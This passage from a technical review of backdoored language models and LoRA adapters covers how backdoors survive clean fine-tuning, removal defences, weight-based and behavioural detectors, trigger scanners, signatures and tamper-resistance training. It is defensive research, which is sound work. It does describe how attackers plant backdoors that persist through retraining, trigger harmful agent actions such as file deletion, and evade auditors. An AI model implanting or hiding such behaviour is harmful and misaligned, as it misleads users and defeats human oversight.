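Cui and colleagues summarise the new attack as two to four times as successful as earlier methods after clean training, but their detailed results vary more. By the end of that training, the new attack was about twice as successful as weight editing and roughly ten times as successful as plain poisoning, or more. Weight editing also persisted well, but it worked only about half the time before clean training.

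While training on programming and mathematics, the company kept mixing in some clean film reviews so that the model would not forget the earlier task, but this also helped preserve the backdoor attached to that task. When the researchers left the reviews out of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, the attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell from 88% to 81%.

The models were small, and the malicious output was only a fixed refusal to answer. Still, the results show that an attacker can prepare for retraining, so a company can't rely on the high rate of forgetting found in studies of plain backdoors.

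### Why cleaning with LoRA works poorly

None of the later training in that study used LoRA, though a company with a limited budget would probably choose it. Full fine-tuning can overwrite the poisoned weights, but LoRA leaves them unchanged and has to counteract them with the weights it adds.

Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that LoRA is poor at removing backdoors mainly because its corrections are too weak and point in the wrong directions. Researchers have often blamed its low rank instead. Liang and colleagues found that LoRA can resist backdoors, but their finding is about training on poisoned examples, before the model has a backdoor. Once the backdoor is in the weights, LoRA's small changes to the model are a disadvantage.

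Let W be the poisoned matrix and sBA the correction that the company trains on clean data, where s stands for the scaling factor α/r. According to Luong and Chen, the model gives the right answer despite the trigger if

s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] · (σ_W / σ_BA)

- σ_W and σ_BA are the largest singular values of W and BA, meaning the most by which each matrix can lengthen a vector.
- ρ_bd measures how strongly W pushes an input with the trigger towards the attacker's answer, as a fraction of the strongest push possible.
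- ρ_cl measures how strongly BA pushes a clean input towards the right answer, again as a fraction of the maximum.
- ρ_tr measures how much the trigger can weaken that push. The formula applies only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

Suppose, for illustration, that σ_W is 50 times σ_BA, ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.6 and ρ_tr is 0.1. The threshold is then (0.5 / 0.5) × 50 = 50. In the experiments, s was 1 or 2 during ordinary LoRA training, so a correction with s that low would be much too weak to guarantee success.

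The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a correction below the threshold could still remove a backdoor. The proof also covers only a single-layer classifier. Its stated assumption makes ρ_bd a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, but the proof requires an upper bound. The result holds once this error is fixed.

Measurements on real models fit the explanation fairly well. In BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, the largest singular values of the LoRA corrections were far smaller than those of the original weights. When Luong and Chen multiplied a finished correction for a LLaMA model by increasingly large factors, the attack success rate at first stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. Very large factors also made the model less accurate on clean text, so scaling up the correction is not a good remedy by itself.

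The paper's own method, RoRA (regularised low-rank adaptation), randomly switches off part of the original weights during training, which forces the correction to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises corrections that overlap with the main directions of the original weights, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it enlarges the correction in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights.

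The table shows the range of attack success rates after clean training, across three models and two kinds of trigger. Before clean training, the rate was above 95% for all the models.

| Training method | Film reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 87–100% | 84–100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 9–78% | 20–100% |
| RoRA | 2–17% | 1–10% |

On a third task, judging whether sentences were grammatical, ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 98% or more in every case. RoRA lowered the rate much more in some cases but left it at 60% in one and 75% in another.

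The comparison probably overstates RoRA's advantage. Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for RoRA, but took the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from an earlier paper. RoRA can be sensitive to its settings. In the LLaMA model on film reviews, the attack success rate was about 2% after switching off 10% of the original weights, but 54% after switching off 5%. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so it wouldn't know which setting had worked. All three tasks involved choosing a label rather than writing an answer, and the researchers had poisoned the models through full fine-tuning, not with a merged adapter.

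### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Fine-tuning on clean examples does little to remove a backdoor because the examples don't activate it, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write examples that do. In several studies from 2026, the defender instead adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears as well.

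This could work if both backdoors use the same internal mechanism. Two backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests may have different triggers, but each has to switch the model from refusing to complying. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the average change each trigger made to the model's internal vectors and compared the directions of those changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6–0.8 for triggers of different types. Some of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar answers.

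In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 55–93% to 0–7% across three types of trigger. LoRA was used both to insert the backdoors and to remove them. LoRA can therefore remove a backdoor when the training examples activate the right mechanism, at least if LoRA also inserted it. The table compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

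| Defence | Trigger: inserted text | Trigger: writing style | Trigger: sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Setting half the adapter's numbers to zero | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Compressing the weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Second backdoor, then removal | 1% | 7% | 2% |

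CROW and BEEAR are earlier methods for removing backdoors. BEEAR worked well against backdoors that used inserted text, but it lowered the model's score for helpful answers from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Adding and then removing a second backdoor kept that score about the same or raised it slightly in Llama, but lowered it somewhat in Mistral. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no recognisable refusal, so some "successful" replies may have been useless to an attacker.

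The main weakness of this defence is that the defender has to know what behaviour the attacker wanted. A second backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it and designed a backdoor to avoid it.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that later fine-tuning does not always have to match a backdoor closely to remove it. The study used backdoors that made Qwen3-8B delete files, transfer money or take other unwanted actions. In 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor with a different trigger and action erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first backdoor survived, weakened, or was redirected so that its trigger set off the second backdoor's action.

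Removing the second backdoor then also removed most of the first backdoors that were still working. The first backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. All the backdoors made the agent carry out an unrelated action before resuming the user's task, so they may have shared more of their mechanism than their different actions suggest.

An attacker can make the defence less effective by installing several backdoors together. In that case, adding a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals. Also removing the new backdoor cleared 19 of the 21 cases that Huang and colleagues followed up. Even after a successful removal, when the model no longer acted on the original trigger, they found traces of the trigger in its middle layers.

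Bouger and colleagues likewise found that training a model to ignore one trigger often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor for German also removed the one for French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived the removal of every other kind.

None of these studies tested bad security advice. An IT department that suspected its help chatbot had a backdoor would have to guess that the attacker wanted users to have weak passwords before it could build a suitable second backdoor. If it had already found the trigger, it could use a more direct method, such as the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which edits the weights so that the model answers as if the trigger were absent.

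## Detecting poisoned adapters and tracing where they came from

An attacker who wants to mislead as many employees as possible would have the help chatbot recommend short passwords to everyone who asks. But then a tester who asks about passwords gets the bad advice too. If the behaviour appears in a share p of the answers on its subject, the probability that n independent questions all miss it is

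(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 90% chance of showing the malicious behaviour on each question, a tester who asks three questions will miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the tester needs 299 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A backdoored model may show the behaviour only when a question contains the trigger, so a tester who never includes the trigger may never see it, however many questions they ask.

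Real test questions are rarely independent. Three rewordings of one question may all happen to get a good answer, and asking more questions doesn't help a tester who asks only about one topic, such as printers, or doesn't recognise bad advice.

Because a backdoor activates only when its trigger appears, it is harder to detect but affects fewer people. The smaller reach doesn't matter to attackers who plan to type the trigger themselves, for example to get a message past a security filter. An attacker who wants to mislead employees needs a trigger that employees will use without knowing it. A more common trigger affects more of them, but testers are also more likely to use it by accident. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a theoretical result that a backdoor also reduces a model's ordinary performance more if text like the trigger is common in clean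 data.

Backdoors can also be easier to set off than the attacker intended. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave poisoned models random parts of their triggers. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. A tester may therefore need to find only part of a trigger.

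### Probing an adapter with many phrases

The adapters that Lelle poisoned were security filters that let an attack through if it contained the trigger. To detect them, Lelle added each of a set of test phrases to known attacks and measured the share that got through with each phrase. Two numbers summarise the results for an adapter:

- **Average:** the mean of these shares over all the phrases.
- **Gap:** the highest share minus the average.

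With 20 poisoned training examples, the most effective phrase got 53% of attacks past the filter and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. With 25 examples, the backdoor also responded to several similar phrases, which raised the average to 30%, but the gap still grew to 70 points. A clean adapter had a gap of about two points.

Researchers often use AUC to measure how well such a score separates poisoned adapters from clean ones. AUC is the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Lelle's main test set had 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, which gives 120 pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter.

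| Test phrases | AUC of gap | AUC of average | Poisoned adapters found, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the trigger and similar phrases | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 with either |
| Include similar phrases only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 with either |
| Include neither | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 with gap, 26 with average |

Even without any phrase resembling the trigger, the two scores put 109 and 111 of the 120 pairs in the right order. All the adapters they missed were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the trigger itself worked only 31–56% of the time on average.

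For the last column, Lelle set the threshold just high enough to flag none of the four clean adapters. This guarantees no false alarms among those four, which are too few to show how often the detector would flag other clean adapters. The detector did worse with a second trigger made of ordinary words, and the gap score failed completely when the test phrases missed that trigger.

The same threshold flagged all six poisoned adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and cleared the one clean adapter. As before, some of the test phrases resembled the trigger.

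A filter gives only two verdicts, so the tester knows which mistake to look for. The help chatbot answers in free text, so an auditor who knows nothing about the attack can't be sure whether to look for bad advice about passwords, encryption or something else.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a test set for this broader problem, made up of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious. The researchers used several methods to train the models not to confess to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

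Behaviours were easier to find when models had learned them from artificial documents than from demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour itself. An attacker who trains an adapter on bad answers to questions, as Lit and colleagues did, is using demonstrations. Training the models more thoroughly to avoid detection made the audits even harder.

### Looking for signs of poisoning in the weights

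An auditor can also examine an adapter without running the model. Lelle calculated the typical size of the numbers in each correction BA:

size = √(sum of the squared numbers / how many numbers there are)

In the two-dimensional example, BA contains a single 1 and three zeros, so its size is √(1/4) = 0.5. Each of Lelle's adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 196 matrices, so each had 196 sizes. The standard deviation of these sizes, which measures how unevenly training changed the matrices, was higher in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one.

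The poisoned adapters were perfectly separated from the clean ones, but by a narrow margin. The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119 (in units of 0.0001), so the lowest poisoned value was 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle describes this margin as about ten times the spread among the clean adapters, but on these figures it is about a third of that spread.

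Two adapters with three and five poisoned examples also scored above the clean range, although their backdoors didn't work. The measure might therefore respond to any change in the training data, harmful or not. Lelle's clean adapters all had the same training data, so the experiment can't rule this out.

The next table shows the AUC of two measures on three base models: the unevenness of the sizes and their average.

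| Base model | Adapters | Unevenness | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 0.56 | 1.000 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the unevenness measure put only 49 of 76 pairs in the right order, apparently because of the random numbers each adapter starts with. Poisoning raised the measure by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller Qwen model, but by only about a quarter of the standard deviation in the larger one. In the larger model, different starting numbers changed the result more than poisoning did, and testing more clean adapters would not fix this.

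Lelle tried 19 measures, and none had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model. The average's perfect score on Llama is weak evidence, because with only six adapters, one of many measures could easily separate them by chance. Thresholds also depended on rank. The threshold set for rank-16 adapters detected none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

Khilar reports that TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, similarly found that weight analysis worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models.

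Other detectors learn to classify adapters from many examples. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced one that needs only the adapter's parameters, along with PADBench, a collection of clean and backdoored adapters for various base models. The detector reportedly works on adapter ranks and backdoor types absent from its training data, but the paper doesn't claim that it transfers to new base models, where Lelle's measures performed worst.

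*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) is based on the idea that backdoors leave a distinctive pattern in the main directions of BA. Lelle's results mostly count against this. Several measures of how strongly BA was concentrated in a few directions did little better than chance, though one related measure reached an AUC of 0.917. The 2026 detector also examines the attention matrices, which Lelle found were enlarged less by poisoning than the feed-forward matrices.

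Detectors of this kind need known examples. According to Khilar, one used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, far more than a company checking a single download is likely to have. The company could buy detection from a vendor instead. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announces a two-stage detector, though this is the vendor's claim about its own work.

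### Searching a model for its trigger

Merging an adapter into its base model removes the separate file that adapter detectors need. The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe works on complete models, and it doesn't need the original base model or any knowledge of the attacker's aim. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them.

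The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this 510 times with different rules for choosing the next word. In tests on 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, some trained with LoRA, the output often contained whole poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The models reproduced these more accurately than their clean examples.

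The scanner then collects fragments of text that keep recurring in the output and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs that a fragment is a trigger:

- The words of the prompt give the fragment little attention, as if the model were processing it separately.
- The model's choice of reply becomes more predictable.
- The reply differs greatly from the reply to the same prompt without the fragment.

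Predictability can be expressed as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible reply. If a model is equally likely to give either of two replies, H is 1. If a trigger makes one of them 99% likely, H falls to 0.08.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models is a small sample for estimating the false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

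The help chatbot would be a harder case because it can word its bad advice in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attention and entropy signs were weaker for a backdoor that made a model write insecure code, which also varies, than for one that produced a fixed sentence. If the chatbot gives bad advice unconditionally, there is no trigger for the scanner to find.

The scanner also depends on the model reproducing its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor whose trigger was a subject and tone instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. This suggests that memorised examples are harder to find when the trigger has no fixed wording, but it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner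 because the researchers generated all the texts with the same settings.

Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers in a model's internal vectors, assuming that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. A defender would still have to test any trigger the model output.

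A company can also watch for backdoors while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal vectors to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests on backdoored models, they had an AUC above 0.99. The company doesn't need to find the trigger in advance, because the classifier can detect the backdoor when a user types the trigger. But if the classifier detects nothing, the model may still have a backdoor whose trigger no one has typed yet.

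### Comparing a merged model with its base

The IT department can find what changed in a merged model by subtracting the weights of the base model that the publisher named. If the result, ΔW, is zero everywhere, the two models have the same weights, and any difference in behaviour must come from something else, such as the chat template. If the publisher only merged a rank-16 adapter, ΔW has a rank of at most 16 in each matrix, apart from rounding. A higher rank means that the publisher made other changes to the weights or named the wrong base.

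None of this shows what the change does, and the subtraction cannot reveal problems in the base model itself. The department can also compare how the two models behave, for example on benchmarks, as with Maiya and colleagues' saboteur. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) takes a third approach, looking for signs of specialised training in the difference between the two models' internal vectors.

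Khilar tried to read the trigger from ΔW without running the suspect model. A backdoor has to respond to its trigger, so training should change how the early layers handle the trigger's tokens. In the two-dimensional example, the malicious correction changes the output for (3, 5) but not for (0, 5), so a token with a large first number would stand out.

Measuring this effect for each token isn't enough, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes some tokens much more than others. When Khilar ranked all the tokens in two unrelated clean models with the same base, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

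z = (score in the suspect model − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

After discarding punctuation and short fragments, the method picks the token with the highest z. In one model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the top candidate was one of the four tokens in the trigger. The method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, so it was not adjusted to fit them.

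Five clean fine-tuned models are enough for the comparison, and they don't have to perform the same task as the suspect model. But the experiments used full fine-tuning, not LoRA, and the question-answering task was artificial. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

Khilar also designed attacks against the method, and two kinds reduced its success to zero. One left the backdoor fully effective and the model just as accurate on clean questions. Failing to find a trigger is therefore weak evidence that there is no backdoor if the attacker knows how the auditor works.

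Finding a backdoor's trigger in the weights doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The auditor should instead use the suspicious token to write test questions and see whether the model misbehaves.

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect. Khilar cites proofs that, for particular kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of them. Khilar also cites an argument that these proofs don't apply to backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples, because a trigger simple enough for the model to learn should also be simple enough for a defender to reconstruct.

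### What signatures and records can establish

Records of an adapter's origin can help when its behaviour and weights don't clearly show whether it was poisoned. A hash can confirm the identity of a public base model, but Lelle notes that a company has no comparable way to verify an adapter's training data, training procedure or author.

A digital signature can help establish who made an adapter. The maker signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved that exact file. If someone alters the adapter and passes it off as the original, the check will fail, as long as the company checking it already has the right public key.

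The signature proves where an adapter came from, but not that it behaves well. Someone who trains an adapter to recommend three-character passwords can sign it as easily as an honest maker can. Signing is still useful, because if one adapter turns out to be malicious, the company can find every other file signed with the same key.

The company can reduce the number of things it has to trust by merging the adapter into the base model itself. It checks the base model's hash, obtains the adapter separately and combines the adapter with the base model. If the maker also publishes a merged version, the two merged models should match apart from rounding. This rules out additional changes to the weights, but not a backdoor in the adapter.

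The company would learn more from the training data. Lelle's poisoned set had 571 examples, few enough for one person to read, and a careful reader might notice the 25 attacks with the wrong label. But a dishonest maker could leave those 25 out of the published set. The company could check the set by training its own adapter on it and comparing the weights, but this might fail, because changing the random starting numbers altered Lelle's larger Qwen adapters more than poisoning did. For a meaningful comparison, the maker would also have to publish those numbers and the other details of the training.

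Security standards recognise the threat. AISLE notes that OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications include supply chains and data and model poisoning, and that NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning covers hidden triggers. AISLE also says that such an attack "has already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration that involved uploading a model which looked just like the real one but inserted false information.

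### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a base model harder to corrupt before they release it. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, describe the aim as finding weights θ that keep harm low even after the worst change an attacker could make:

θ* = argmin over θ of [ max over A of harm(A(θ)) ]

Here A is one way the attacker could fine-tune the model, and A(θ) is the result. The model must also keep its general abilities. Calculating the worst attack exactly at every training step would take far too much computing, so AntiDote trains a second network to produce malicious LoRA corrections quickly. Training alternates between the second network, which learns to make the model prefer harmful replies, and the model, which learns to keep preferring safe ones while those corrections are in place.

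The researchers tested ten open-weight models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, against 52 attacks, including manipulative prompts and changes to the weights. They report at most 27.4% more robustness than earlier defences, with a loss of less than 0.5% on tests of general ability. The safety training concerned harmful requests that a model should refuse. A question about password length is harmless, so a model could pass all these tests and still be easy to train to give bad security advice.

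Independent comparisons give reason for caution about such defences. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps to bring back dangerous biological knowledge, and tested them every 100 steps. They multiplied safety (the share of questions about such knowledge that a model got wrong) by the model's average score on general tests, then combined the results over the whole run into a score where higher is better.

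| Model | Added defence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Two models without an added defence did better than all three defended ones. Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) scored 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for general ability, so it made the model safe mostly by making it useless. The comparison isn't exact, because the undefended Llama was a slightly newer version and each test had only 100 questions. The study did not include AntiDote.

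Even a much better defence would protect only the models that have it. An attacker can take an unprotected base model, train it to give bad advice and upload the merged model as a security chatbot.

A company could respond by accepting only separate adapters and loading them on a hardened base model it chooses. The attacker would then have to make the malicious adapter work on that model. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can download them and keep training the adapter until it works.
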